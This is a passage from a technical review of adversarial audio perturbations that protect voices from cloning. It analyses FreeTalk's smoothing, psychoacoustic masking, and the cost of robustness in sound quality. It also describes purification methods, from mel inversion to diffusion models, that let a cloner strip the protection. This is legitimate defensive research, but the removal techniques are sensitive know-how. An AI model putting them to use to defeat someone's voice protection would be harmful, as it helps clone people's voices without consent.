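The attack results are somewhat encouraging for protection, which is an easier goal than producing an exact phrase. But the speech perturbations that survived Opus and MP3 on Qwen2-Audio were only about 6 dB below the carrier, and their designers had full access to the target model.

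## Smoothing the perturbation

FreeTalk's second measure, noise smoothing, averages each value of the perturbation with its neighbours in time. Pu and colleagues present it in their abstract as a way to make the perturbation more robust, but when they describe the method, they mostly discuss sound quality and concede that smoothing may weaken the protection.

### A five-frame average

Write δ[f, t] for the perturbation's complex number in frequency band f and frame t. Smoothing replaces each number with the mean of five:

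s[f, t] = (δ[f, t − 2] + δ[f, t − 1] + δ[f, t] + δ[f, t + 1] + δ[f, t + 2]) / 5

FreeTalk averages the real and imaginary parts separately, which is the same as averaging the complex numbers. Values of equal size and opposite sign therefore cancel, whereas averaging their magnitudes would keep them. At FreeTalk's settings, five overlapping frames cover 4 × 512 + 1,024 = 3,072 samples, or about 190 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable.

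FreeTalk starts from independent random values. The mean of five such values has a fifth of their variance, so smoothing lowers the energy of the starting perturbation by 7 dB. This figure follows from Pu and colleagues' settings, though they don't calculate it. For a regular pattern, the loss depends on how quickly the pattern repeats.

| Pattern over the frames | Length of one cycle | Amplitude after smoothing |
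|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 100% |
| Repeats every 20 frames | 640 ms | 90% |
| Repeats every 10 frames | 320 ms | 65% |
| Repeats every 5 frames | 160 ms | 0% |
| Repeats every 4 frames | 128 ms | 20%, with the sign reversed |
| Changes sign at every frame | 64 ms | 20% |

Smoothing the random starting values reduces the typical difference between neighbouring frames to 20% of its original size. It also reduces the values themselves to 45% of their original size, so much of the reduction in abruptness comes from lower volume.

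The optimiser can make up some of this loss because smoothing happens inside every step. Adam changes the unsmoothed values, and FreeTalk sets no upper limit on them. These values start with a standard deviation of 1. At FreeTalk's learning rate, each step moves a value by about 0.1, so 100 steps in the same direction could move it by about 10, which is more than enough to restore 7 dB. If the designer smoothed the perturbation only once, after the optimisation, nothing could correct for the loss.

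Compensating for the smoothing is harder when a pattern changes quickly. The backward pass runs through the same average, so a pattern that keeps a fifth of its amplitude also gets a fifth of its gradient. With plain gradient descent, the smoothed version of that pattern would grow 25 times more slowly than a constant pattern. Adam rescales the steps, but the gradients it uses have already been averaged over five frames, so slow patterns dominate them. Optimisation cannot restore a pattern that repeats every five frames, because the average removes it completely.

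FreeTalk's universal version passes the sum of speech and perturbation through a Wiener filter instead of using the five-frame average. This standard noise-reduction filter turns down the parts of a sound where noise seems to dominate. In the printed algorithm, the filter is part of the optimisation, so the perturbation has to work after mild noise reduction. This makes the step more like augmentation than smoothing. The algorithm also computes gradients for slightly altered copies of the perturbation, which favours perturbations that still work after a small change.

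### Smooth coefficients and smooth sound

FreeTalk's smoothing reduces fast changes over time at any pitch, although Pu and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce high-frequency artefacts. It averages over five frames, so a 6 kHz component keeps its full strength if its coefficient stays constant. Averaging five neighbouring samples of the waveform would instead act as a low-pass filter, which would weaken high frequencies and remove 3.2 kHz completely.

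Constant coefficients don't necessarily produce a steady sound either. The frequency bands are 15.625 Hz apart, so a wave in band number k completes k/2 cycles in the 512 samples between the starts of two frames. In band 128, at 2,000 Hz, that is exactly 64 cycles. The inverse transform starts every frame's wave at the phase its coefficient specifies, so with a constant coefficient the next frame's wave is in step with the previous one. In band 129, at about 2,016 Hz, the wave completes 64.5 cycles, and the next frame's wave starts in opposition. In general, a constant coefficient in band k gives frame m the sign

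(−1)^(k·m)

Neighbouring frames therefore add in phase in even bands and with alternating sign in odd bands. Every 32 milliseconds, the tone in an odd band fades to zero halfway between two frames and returns inverted.

A steady tone in an odd band needs a coefficient that changes sign at every frame, and smoothing cuts the amplitude of that alternation to 20%. Smoothing therefore leaves a steady tone at 2,000 Hz unchanged but lowers one 16 Hz higher by 14 dB. This difference is a side effect of measuring phase from the start of each frame, and nothing about hearing or speaker encoders justifies it. A designer could avoid it by reversing the sign of the odd bands in every second frame before averaging, then changing it back afterwards.

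If every coefficient were constant over time, all frames would contain the same waveform, and listeners would hear a buzz that repeats every 512 samples, or about 31 times per second. Smoothing moves FreeTalk's perturbation toward that sound, but not all the way, because the perturbation still varies over time.

Xu smooths over time differently and avoids the problem with signs. The method changes only the magnitudes of the speech's STFT, on a logarithmic scale, and keeps its original phase. It adds a total-variation penalty to the loss:

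Σₖ 1/(T − k) · Σₜ |Δ[t + k] − Δ[t]|

Here Δ[t] is the change to the spectrum in frame t, T is the number of frames, and k runs over several step sizes, so that the penalty covers both fast and slower variation. Repeated swings add to the sum each time, whereas a single lasting change adds only once. An abrupt change can therefore remain if it lowers the rest of the loss enough, while FreeTalk's average spreads every such change over five frames. Xu's stated aim is to improve audio quality, not to make the perturbation survive distortion.

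### Smoothing the received sound or the model

A cloner can also smooth a recording to remove its perturbation. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests, among other removal methods, a median filter, which replaces each sample with the middle value of three neighbours. The filter smooths the speech as well as the perturbation, and the cloner applies it after the speaker has lost control of the recording.

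Randomised smoothing is a defence of the model, and it makes no sound smoother. The model's owner adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer:

g(x) = the answer k with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = k), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

This averages out sharp local changes in the model's decisions. If the noise is large compared with a perturbation, the noisy copies of x and of x + δ have almost the same distribution, so the vote should be the same. For example, if σ is five times the perturbation's total length (the square root of its summed squares), no answer's probability can change by more than 8 percentage points. But the total length of a three-second perturbation at 16 kHz is 219 times its RMS value, so the noise would have to be about 61 dB louder than the perturbation, which would drown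 the speech in most cases.

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, got useful results with much less noise. Voting on whole transcripts failed because 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different ones. They voted word by word instead, and trained the recogniser, DeepSpeech2, on noisy speech. At their higher noise level, these changes lowered the word error rate on ordinary speech from 63% to 12%. An attacker needed a perturbation about ten times larger to obtain even part of a chosen sentence.

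A speaker can't use randomised smoothing for protection, because the cloner controls the model. For someone designing a perturbation, smoothing is another random transformation, so Olivier and Raj's simulated attackers used EOT, with 16 gradients per step.

### Whether smoother perturbations survive better

The case for smoothness comes mostly from research on images. *Guessing Smart* (2018) argues that most winning defences in a 2017 competition were designed to filter out fine detail, and hypothesises that perturbations without such detail would be more robust. *SmoothFool* (2019) adds that cameras blur a printed picture slightly, so they are unlikely to capture sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

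*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that restricting an image perturbation to low frequencies gave a significant gain only against models with a defence. The defended models were about as vulnerable to these perturbations as undefended ones, which suggests that the defences relied on perturbations having fine detail. Smoothness is therefore useful mainly when something removes fine detail before the image reaches the model.

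The closest audio equivalent of a blurred picture is a recording that has lost its high frequencies through a telephone line or a low-bitrate codec. FreeTalk's average doesn't help with this loss because it moves no energy to lower frequencies. The image results better support placing the perturbation in lower bands, which also fits Roh and colleagues' finding that Opus preserved low frequencies best.

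For other transformations, the effect of smoothing over frames could go either way:

- **Compression.** At a 16 kHz sampling rate, MP3 processes sound in blocks of 576 samples, so similarity to the next block gives a perturbation little protection. If smoothing has made it quieter, rounding will remove more of it.
- **Noise reduction.** Many denoisers treat the steady part of a recording as background, because speech changes quickly. A perturbation that changes slowly looks more like background and may be easier to remove.
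- **Time shifts.** After a shift of 256 samples, each new frame lies halfway between two old ones. A coefficient that was constant in an even band keeps its magnitude, which should help. In an odd band, the two halves of the new frame have opposite signs and cancel.

These are predictions based on how the transformations work. A real speech model has its own frame length and may behave differently. The predictions don't support a general rule that smoother perturbations survive better.

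### FreeTalk's test of the two measures

Pu and colleagues tested augmentation and smoothing by switching each on and off. They protected LibriSpeech recordings using X-Vector as the surrogate, cloned the voices with YourTTS, and compared the clones with the original speech using four verification models. The table gives the mismatch rate for ECAPA, the range for the other three models, and the MOS.

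| Augmentation | Smoothing | Mismatch rate, ECAPA | Mismatch rate, other verifiers | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.84 | 0.91–0.97 | 3.37 |
| Yes | No | 0.90 | 0.94–0.99 | 3.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.63 | 0.78–0.87 | 3.30 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 | 0.79–0.91 | 3.23 |

Smoothing weakened the protection. It raised the share of clones that ECAPA accepted as the original speaker from 10% to 30% with augmentation, and from 16% to 37% without it. Augmentation made up for only about a third of the protection lost to smoothing, so the perturbation protected better with neither measure (16% accepted) than with both (30%), which is FreeTalk's normal setup.

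The last row uses the same settings as the main experiments, where the four corresponding rates differ by at most 0.02. If runs typically vary by that much, the drop of about 0.20 from smoothing is far too large to be chance. Augmentation's gain of 0.06 to 0.07 with ECAPA also exceeds that variation, but its gains of 0.01 to 0.04 with the other verifiers are less certain.

In Pu and colleagues' results, the MOS is 0.07 lower with smoothing, whether or not augmentation is on, although they write that smoothing improves audio quality. Each score has a spread of about 0.2, and they don't specify how many recordings it covers, so the difference may be due to chance, but the figures give no evidence of an improvement.

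It's also unclear which recordings the MOS rates. Pu and colleagues describe it as the quality of the protected audio, which shouldn't depend on the cloning model because protection comes before cloning. In the main results, the word error rate accordingly has a single value for each dataset, but the MOS differs slightly between cloning models. This suggests that the MOS rates the cloned speech. If so, the comparison doesn't show how smoothing affects the recording a speaker would publish.

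Smoothing may have weakened the protection by removing energy from the perturbation. Both versions use a noise level λ of 0.05, but smoothing makes the starting perturbation 7 dB quieter. In a separate test, Pu and colleagues found that protection generally improves as λ rises. Matching the starting energy would have required lowering λ to about 0.022 without smoothing, or raising it to about 0.11 with smoothing. The optimiser can compensate, so the final difference in energy could be smaller, but the paper doesn't report the loudness of the finished perturbations.

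Smoothing also restricts the perturbations the optimiser can produce. A four-second clip has about 125 frames, and averaging over five frames effectively leaves each band with roughly 25 independent values. This restriction could account for some of the lost protection, even at equal loudness.

Pu and colleagues never altered the protected recordings before cloning them, so none of these figures measures how well the perturbations survive. A smoothed perturbation might still do better after compression or filtering, but it would have to make up a large deficit.

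### Placing the perturbation in strong parts of the speech

Choosing where in the recording to put the perturbation can also help it survive. *MUTE* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this to protect speech from talking-head generators, which animate a portrait to match a recording. Its perturbation makes the lips in the generated video move out of sync with the speech.

The method penalises any part of the perturbation that lies where the speech is weak:

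penalty = ‖δ − inverse STFT of (M · STFT of δ)‖²

The mask M is 1 where the original speech is strong and lower elsewhere. If the whole perturbation lies where M is 1, the masked copy is identical to it and the penalty is zero. Any part elsewhere shrinks in the masked copy, and the difference adds to the penalty. The restriction is mild because the mask favours frequencies from 80 to 7,600 Hz and its magnitude criterion lowers only the weakest quarter of the values.

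Kim and colleagues reason that filters and denoisers tend to suppress weak sounds, so a perturbation among the strong parts of speech is harder to remove. They tested several weights for the penalty, including 0, which switches it off. They scored the videos with SyncNet, a model that rates how well lips match speech. A lower score means stronger protection, and video made from unprotected recordings scored 5.66. They used Demucs, a model that separates sound sources, as a denoiser.

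| Weight of the penalty | No processing | Resampled to 8 kHz and back | Demucs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 3.18 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 2.91 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.93 | 1.49 |
| 20 | 1.45 | 2.97 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 1.47 | 3.02 | 1.68 |

Unlike FreeTalk's ablation, this experiment isolates one design choice and tests it after processing. Part of the improvement appears even without processing, so the fairest measure of survival is how much each kind of processing raises the score. The denoiser Demucs raised it by 0.32 without the penalty and by 0.20 with a penalty weight of 5. Resampling raised it by 1.69 without the penalty and by 1.58 with it. The penalty therefore helped noticeably against Demucs but hardly at all against resampling, which removes everything above 4 kHz, however strong it is.

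Kim and colleagues didn't test lossy compression. The benefit may not extend to it, because codecs can round more coarsely where the speech signal is strong.

In another test, a purifier designed with knowledge of MUTE averaged the STFT magnitudes over neighbouring frames and frequency bands and raised the score to 4.27, more than any other processing tested. A perturbation that already varied slowly might lose less to such averaging. But the purifier also optimised a correction using the original, unprotected recording, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from the averaging.

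### What a fair test of smoothing would hold equal

A fair comparison would match the loudness of the smoothed and unsmoothed perturbations at the end of the optimisation, which using the same λ doesn't do. Matching their sound quality would be better still, because two perturbations with the same energy can differ in how audible they are. Kim and colleagues did this when they compared MUTE with earlier methods. They adjusted the limits on individual samples, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.01, until the speech quality was comparable.

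Both versions would also need to use the same recordings, surrogate, augmentations and number of steps, and to be run several times from different random starting values. The cloning models would then receive the protected recordings, both as they are and after each of several transformations, such as added noise, trimming, MP3 compression, resampling and noise reduction. Recordings without the perturbation would need the same processing for comparison.

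Distinguishing a mismatch rate of 0.70 from one of 0.80, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 290 independent clones for each version. It takes more if many of the clones come from the same speaker. Smoothing would count as a robustness measure if processing reduced the smoothed version's mismatch rate less than the unsmoothed version's. It would be worth using if the smoothed version's rate were also higher after processing.

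## What robustness costs in sound quality

Robust perturbations are usually easier to hear, because they have to be louder or use parts of the sound that people notice.

### Why a robust perturbation is louder

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner found that their perturbations for DeepSpeech had to be about 10 dB louder to survive random noise at −30 dB, and about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression. Their ordinary perturbations had an average peak of −31 dB relative to the carrier, or about 3% of its peak amplitude. The increases would raise that to about 9% for noise and 16% for MP3. These figures apply to one old recogniser and to attacks with a demanding goal, an exact transcript.

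Part of the extra loudness is a margin that keeps the recording past the decision boundary after each likely transformation. In a linear model, a margin against noise would add little loudness. If the noise is as loud as the perturbation and has an RMS value of σ, the perturbation for a four-second clip has a Euclidean length of 253σ. Adding a margin of 3σ makes it only 1.2% longer, or 0.1 dB louder. Most of the 10 dB increase therefore probably comes from the recogniser's curvature, which makes noise far more harmful than it would be in a linear model.

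A perturbation also has to be louder if some transformations destroy part of it, because the remaining components need more amplitude for the same effect. In a linear model, let p be the share of the squared gradient that lies in components which survive every transformation. The perturbation then needs to be louder by

−10 · log₁₀(p) dB

Losing half of the squared gradient raises the required perturbation level by 3 dB, and losing nine tenths raises it by 10 dB. An increase of 15 dB would mean that only about 3% of the squared gradient remained usable. In the two-frequency example, a fifth remained usable, so the increase was 7 dB. Noise, delays and codecs damage different components, so each transformation added to the optimisation can further reduce the usable fraction, p.

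### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

A loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in pitch. Designers can use this effect, called psychoacoustic masking, to put a perturbation where people won't hear it, even if that makes the perturbation louder overall.

The masking model that Qin and colleagues used for their attacks on Lingvo has three steps for each STFT frame:

1. Find the maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that people could hear in silence and that are louder than anything else close by in pitch.
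2. Estimate how much each masker hides at neighbouring frequencies.
3. Combine these estimates with the threshold in quiet, the faintest sound people can hear at each frequency when nothing else is playing.

The result is a masking threshold θ[k] for each band k. If D[k] is the perturbation's level in decibels and K is the number of bands, the loss term for one frame is

L_mask = (1/K) · Σₖ max(D[k] − θ[k], 0)

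Suppose the thresholds in four bands are 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB, and the perturbation's levels are 35, 34, 20 and 16 dB. The perturbation is 4 dB too loud in the second band and 6 dB too loud in the fourth, so the penalty, averaged over the four bands, is 10/4 = 2.5. Making the perturbation quieter in the first band would not reduce the penalty, even though it is loudest there, because the speech already hides it.

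The optimiser has to reduce L + α · L_mask, where L is the usual loss and α sets the weight of inaudibility. Qin and colleagues found this difficult when the perturbation was large, so they split the work into two stages. In the first, they ignore masking and look for a small perturbation that works, limiting its size at every sample. In the second, they start from that perturbation, remove the limit and add the masking term. They raise α while the perturbation keeps working and lower it when it stops.

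For the robust version, they first optimised over simulated rooms, then added the masking term while still using random rooms. They used the masking threshold of the original speech instead of recomputing it for each room. A room scales the speech and the perturbation together in each band, so a hidden perturbation should stay hidden after playback.

### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues asked online listeners three questions about untouched and perturbed recordings. The ordinary perturbations in the table came from Carlini and Wagner's method.

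| Listeners' answers | Ordinary | Masked | Robust | Robust and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 66% | 23% | 100% | 83% |
| Picked out the original from a pair | 82% | 66% | 97% | 89% |
| Heard a difference from the original | 76% | 24% | 95% | 71% |

Guessing would give 50% in the second row. In the third, listeners reported a difference 15% of the time even when both clips were the same. Masking made the non-robust perturbation almost inaudible, but most listeners still noticed the robust one, and masking lowered its success rate in simulated rooms.

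Ettenhofer et al. used a more detailed masking model, which treats tones and noise-like sounds as different kinds of masker. They compared the same four kinds of perturbation in a survey of 25 colleagues and friends. The listeners judged 82% of the untouched clips to be clean. They also ranked the four versions of a recording from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Perturbation | Average SNR | Clips judged clean | Average rank |
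|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.7 dB | 14% | 2.58 |
| Robust | 15.6 dB | 2% | 3.68 |
| Masked | 7.1 dB | 36% | 1.18 |
| Robust and masked | 3.6 dB | 6% | 2.56 |

Listeners ranked the masked perturbation best, even though it had about 37 times the power of the ordinary one. The robust and masked version was 19 dB louder than the ordinary one, but listeners ranked the two equally. The decibels that robustness adds are therefore a poor guide to how much worse a recording sounds.

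In the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, masking also made robust perturbations easier to find. The search succeeded for 76.5% of the combinations of recording and phrase, compared with 71.5% without masking. The average word error rate against the target phrase in simulated rooms fell from 37% to 26%. Qin and colleagues had found the opposite, probably because they made a robust perturbation first and then fitted it under the masking threshold. Ettenhofer and colleagues instead used masking from the start, in place of a penalty on size, which let the robust perturbation become 12 dB louder.

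### Codecs discard what people cannot hear

Masking tends to move a perturbation to parts of the signal that compression is likely to remove. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter (2019) added a masking-based penalty to attacks on 100 recordings. The average SNR fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the perturbation became louder, but the PESQ quality score rose from 3.3 to 4.0. In their example, the perturbation was spread almost evenly over all frequencies until the penalty moved most of it to high frequencies, especially when nobody was speaking. Low-bitrate codecs often remove these high frequencies.

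Szurley and Kolter took their masking model from the MPEG audio standard, which also defines MP3, and so did Ettenhofer and colleagues. Their perturbations therefore tend to fall where MP3 rounds most coarsely.

*SceneGuard* uses this argument against inaudible protection in general, but doesn't measure how much of such a perturbation a codec removes. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Ettenhofer and colleagues report testing their masked perturbations with a codec, so the argument is based mainly on how codecs work.

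Xu's method partly avoids this conflict by also changing the audible parts of the speech, which a codec has to keep. It can raise or lower each value there by up to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. Xu doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but the limit is 1.3 dB if it is natural and 3 dB if it is base 10. A codec's rounding may still blur such small changes.

### Perturbations that sound like an echo or a background

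Another response to this conflict is to let people hear the perturbation but make it sound ordinary. Reverberation is a natural model, because listeners are used to hearing speech in rooms. The perturbation would then consist of delayed copies of the speech:

δ[n] = a₁·x[n − 1] + a₂·x[n − 2] + a₃·x[n − 3] + …

The designer optimises the coefficients a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and can add a penalty that keeps them close to a plausible room's echo pattern. The perturbation is strong where the speech is strong and fades when the speech stops, so a codec can't easily discard it as inaudible detail. *SceneGuard* describes an earlier system, VoiceBlock, that evades speaker recognition with a related filter whose coefficients change over time.

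This approach gives the optimiser much less freedom, because a fixed filter might have 1,000 coefficients to adjust, while a three-second clip has 48,000 samples. Developers also train some speaker encoders, including X-Vector, on speech with reverberation, so an ordinary echo may hardly change the embedding, and an echo strange enough to change it may no longer sound like a room.

*SceneGuard* uses matching background noise instead. The optimiser can only turn this noise up or down at each sample, and a penalty favours gradual changes, so it has less freedom than with an ordinary perturbation. In the main test of speech quality, the noise was 10 to 20 dB below the speech. The words remained clear, with an STOI of 0.986 out of a maximum of 1 and a word error rate of 3.6%. The sound quality was much worse, with a PESQ score of 2.03, while *SceneGuard* counts scores above 3 as good.

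The protection was weak relative to that loss of quality. *SceneGuard* measures protection by the fall in similarity between speaker embeddings, and reports how protection changed with the permitted level of noise.

| SNR | Fall in speaker similarity | STOI | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 dB | 1.8% | 0.997 | 0.9% |
| 15–25 dB | 3.2% | 0.993 | 1.8% |
| 10–20 dB | 5.5% | 0.986 | 3.6% |
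| 5–10 dB | 7.9% | 0.942 | 8.2% |

Even noise only 5 to 10 dB below the speech lowered the similarity by less than a tenth. Optimised noise lowered it by 5.5%, compared with 2.8% for the same kind of noise without optimisation. Gaussian noise in the same SNR range lowered it by 3.2% and gave a worse PESQ score.

*SceneGuard* also tested a model that clones a voice from a reference recording without further training. The share of successful clones fell from 20.0% with unprotected references to 13.3% with protected ones. If the test had 30 attempts, successes would have fallen from six to four, which could easily be chance. The model was also a weak attack, since it failed 80% of the time without any protection.

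The case for this method depends on people accepting the noise as natural, but the study did not test this with listeners. A matching background sound may be acceptable in a street interview but unwelcome in an audiobook.

### FreeTalk's quality scores

FreeTalk's perturbations for single recordings had an MOS of 3.15 to 3.23. The universal version scored lower, at 2.17 to 3.00. Pu and colleagues tested it at noise levels two to ten times the 0.05 they used for single recordings. The table gives the results for patterns of about one and four seconds. The mismatch rates are for recordings not used in the optimisation and were measured with ECAPA, which was also the surrogate model in this experiment.

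| Noise level | MOS, 1-second pattern | Mismatch rate, 1-second pattern | MOS, 4-second pattern | Mismatch rate, 4-second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.74 | 0.86 | 3.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 2.53 | 0.72 | 2.84 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.87 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 2.50 | 0.86 | 2.62 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 1.00 | 2.81 | 0.86 |

Quality tends to fall as the noise level rises, though not steadily. For each pattern length, the runs with the strongest protection have the lowest MOS values. The pattern with the highest score, 3.00, gave almost no protection. For single recordings, the MOS also fell gradually as Pu and colleagues raised the noise level or widened the range of perturbed frequencies.

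These scores don't show how much the protection lowers sound quality, because Pu and colleagues give no MOS for the untouched recordings. Protected recordings from LibriSpeech, which is clean read speech, scored almost the same as those from VoxCeleb1, which contains interviews from YouTube, though one would expect the read speech to score higher. The perturbation may dominate the score, or the MOS may be for the cloned speech, a possibility also raised by the smoothing results.

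### Silence-the-Mimic and AntiFake at similar protection

Xu compared Silence-the-Mimic with AntiFake, a 2023 protection method that includes sound quality in its loss. With the cloning model FreeVC, AntiFake's official setting did worse on both protection and sound quality. ECAPA rejected 77.2% of the clones with AntiFake and 98.8% with Silence-the-Mimic. The MOS was 3.26 for AntiFake and 3.80 for Silence-the-Mimic.

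That comparison depends on the weight Xu chose by hand for quality in AntiFake's loss. Xu also tried other weights and numbers of steps, so one can pick the AntiFake setting whose ECAPA rejection rate is closest to that of Silence-the-Mimic (STM in the table).

| Cloning model | Rejected, STM | Rejected, AntiFake | MOS, STM | MOS, AntiFake | PESQ, STM | PESQ, AntiFake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
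| GPT-SoVITS | 95.4% | 96.6% | 3.26 | 2.85 | 2.54 | 1.59 |
| FreeVC | 98.8% | 95.0% | 3.80 | 1.57 | 2.86 | 1.22 |
| QuickVC | 99.6% | 97.2% | 3.64 | 2.02 | 2.59 | 1.09 |
| TriAAN-VC | 65.6% | 67.2% | 2.86 | 2.98 | 2.36 | 2.03 |

For the first three models, Silence-the-Mimic sounded better at similar protection, according to both measures. The size of the difference is less certain. With FreeVC, AntiFake's MOS rose from 1.57 to 2.88 at a setting with a rejection rate of 88.0%, so the last few points of protection greatly reduced its quality. For QuickVC, all four of Xu's quality scores at the matched setting are identical to those for a GPT-SoVITS setting, which suggests a copying error. Another AntiFake setting for QuickVC had a rejection rate of 92.2% and an MOS of 2.91, still well below 3.64.

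TriAAN-VC is the exception. At similar protection, AntiFake had a slightly higher MOS but a lower PESQ score than Silence-the-Mimic. With a different quality weight, AntiFake reached a 90.6% rejection rate at an MOS of 2.60, which was much stronger protection than Silence-the-Mimic achieved on this model.

Xu doesn't give scores for untouched recordings either, but one AntiFake setting provides a rough substitute. It changed the audio so little that ECAPA rejected only 3.3% of the FreeVC clones, and its MOS was 3.80, the same as Silence-the-Mimic's. Silence-the-Mimic's strong protection therefore seems to have lowered predicted quality only a little, at least on this model.

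Much of that quality depends on the method's penalty for abrupt changes over time. When Xu removed the penalty, the MOS with FreeVC fell from 3.80 to 2.74, while the rejection rate barely changed. In FreeTalk's tests, by contrast, smoothing weakened the protection without improving the MOS.

Both methods could use the encoders of the four cloning models, but not the encoder of ElevenLabs, a commercial system. In a test on ElevenLabs, AntiFake protected better, with a rejection rate of 81.8% compared with 71.5% for Silence-the-Mimic, but its MOS was lower, at 2.30 compared with 3.37. Xu reports no ElevenLabs results at matched protection, so the test doesn't show which method offers the better trade-off on that system.

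Xu ran all the AntiFake experiments, and AntiFake's developers might have chosen better settings. Xu tested only Silence-the-Mimic on processed recordings, so the study doesn't show which method's protection would survive processing better.

### Limits of the quality measures

NISQA, the neural network that predicts Xu's MOS values, is probably most reliable for distortions like those in its training data, and a computed perturbation may sound quite different. PESQ is a useful check because it works differently, and it mostly agrees with NISQA in Xu's results. The two disagree for TriAAN-VC, so only listeners could settle which method sounds better there.

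PESQ compares the protected recording with the original and lowers the score for differences that are audible according to its hearing model. Szurley and Kolter argue that PESQ makes listening tests unnecessary, but it doesn't measure whether a difference bothers listeners. Added traffic noise lowers the score even if a listener would expect traffic in the recording, so *SceneGuard*'s score of 2.03 may understate how acceptable its recordings are.

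An unchanged word error rate is weak evidence of good sound, because both people and recognisers can correctly transcribe speech that sounds bad. FreeTalk's word error rate was zero in every test, including the one with an MOS of 2.17. In the survey by Ettenhofer and colleagues, listeners transcribed every version correctly but judged only 2% of the clips with robust perturbations to be clean.

Listeners' answers also depend on the other clips in the test. In a study by Qin and colleagues, listeners reported noise in 19% of untouched clips when the other clips had quiet perturbations, but in only 6% when the others had obvious ones. Qin and colleagues suggest that the obvious noise made clean recordings easier to recognise.

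For these reasons, scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other. FreeTalk's MOS of about 3.2 and Silence-the-Mimic's 3.80 come from different recordings, and the rating scales may differ too. PESQ scales also differ. *SceneGuard* gives the maximum as 4.5 but lists 4.64 for clean speech, probably because it used the wideband version of the measure, which has a higher maximum.

Qin and colleagues (2019) and Ettenhofer and colleagues (2023) ran listening tests on attacks against speech recognisers. For voice protection, *SceneGuard* and Xu report only computed scores. Measuring how much quality a speaker gives up would require listeners to rate protected and untouched recordings in the same test, without knowing which was which.

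## Transformations chosen to remove the perturbation

Noise, trimming and compression usually happen for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. A website compresses every upload the same way, so a speaker can list the likely changes before publishing and optimise the perturbation over random samples of them. In purification, someone chooses the processing after receiving the audio and keeps whatever removes the perturbation.

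### The advantage of moving second

Let S(y) be how closely a clone made from the recording y matches the speaker's real voice. Against accidental transformations, the speaker wants a low average of S, which EOT can provide. Against a cloner who can choose any purification method p from a set P, the speaker needs a low maximum:

minimise max over p in P of S(p(x + δ)) over δ

A perturbation that withstands most removal methods can still fail against one of them. Suppose it has a 95% chance of withstanding each of 20 methods. If the outcomes were independent, at least one method would defeat it 64% of the time. Real methods resemble one another, which lowers that figure, but the cloner can also vary each method's settings and switch cloning models. A well-protected recording still sounds like the speaker, so the cloner can easily judge each clone by comparing it with the recording by ear.

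The set P also grows after publication. A speaker can protect later recordings with a better method, but the copies that other people have already saved stay useful to a cloner for years because voices change slowly.

In voice protection, the person removing the perturbation has the advantage of moving second. In attacks on speech systems, the attacker has that advantage, because the operator installs a defence first and the attacker can study it before computing a perturbation. The operator can replace the defence later, but usually only after noticing an attack.

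### Simple processing

A cloner can weaken a perturbation without knowing how it was made. Simple ways to do this include rounding the samples to fewer levels (quantisation), resampling the recording to a lower rate and back, filtering out some frequencies and smoothing the waveform. Mel inversion is more drastic. It reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram, which discards the phase and stores only the strength of a few dozen frequency bands, spaced roughly as people perceive pitch. It then estimates a waveform that fits the spectrogram.

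Xu's four tests of Silence-the-Mimic on FreeVC covered all of these except smoothing, and the rejection rate stayed above 90% in all four. Mel inversion was the most damaging: the verification model accepted 44 of 500 clones after it, compared with six without processing. Mel inversion discards the phase, but this harms Silence-the-Mimic less than most methods because it perturbs only magnitudes.

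The test used fixed operations with settings chosen in advance. Nobody adjusted them to the perturbation or tried to repair the damage they did to the voice, so the test doesn't show how well Silence-the-Mimic would work against a determined cloner.

Other protections also withstand such processing. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a verification model accepted clones made from protected speech. Averaged over three protection methods, the model accepted about 10% of the clones without processing, 11% after quantisation, 17% after resampling, 22% after filtering or median smoothing, and 25% after mel inversion. Xu's high rejection rates are therefore partly due to how weak the operations are.

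### Purification with diffusion models

A stronger approach is to rebuild the recording with a neural network trained on ordinary speech. A neural codec such as EnCodec does this as a side effect of compression. Diffusion models can be used specifically to remove the perturbation. They add random noise to the recording, then remove the noise in small steps using a network trained on clean speech. If the added noise is much louder than the perturbation, protected and unprotected recordings become nearly indistinguishable, so the network has little information from which to restore the perturbation.

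The noise also hides details of the voice, and the network fills them in with typical speech, so different speakers start to sound alike if there is too much noise. If there is too little, part of the perturbation survives.

Fan and colleagues tested this approach against AttackVC, AntiFake and VoiceGuard protections. They cloned voices with three text-to-speech models (YourTTS, SV2TTS and Tortoise) and three models that convert one person's speech into another person's voice (DiffVC, OpenVoice V2 and SeedVC). The recordings were five sentences from each of 25 LibriSpeech speakers. The test included only clones that had fooled at least one of two verification models when made from the untouched recordings, so weak cloning doesn't explain the low acceptance rates for protected speech.

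The table gives the percentage of clones that each of the two verification models accepted. AudioPure is an existing diffusion purifier designed to protect speech-command recognisers. PhonePuRe is the new method from *De-AntiFake*.

| Protection | No purification | Mel inversion | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15.2 / 16.4 | 15.9 / 10.5 | 40.1 / 45.1 | 66.0 / 76.2 |
| AttackVC | 10.8 / 10.8 | 31.7 / 21.6 | 73.4 / 77.7 | 75.0 / 86.1 |
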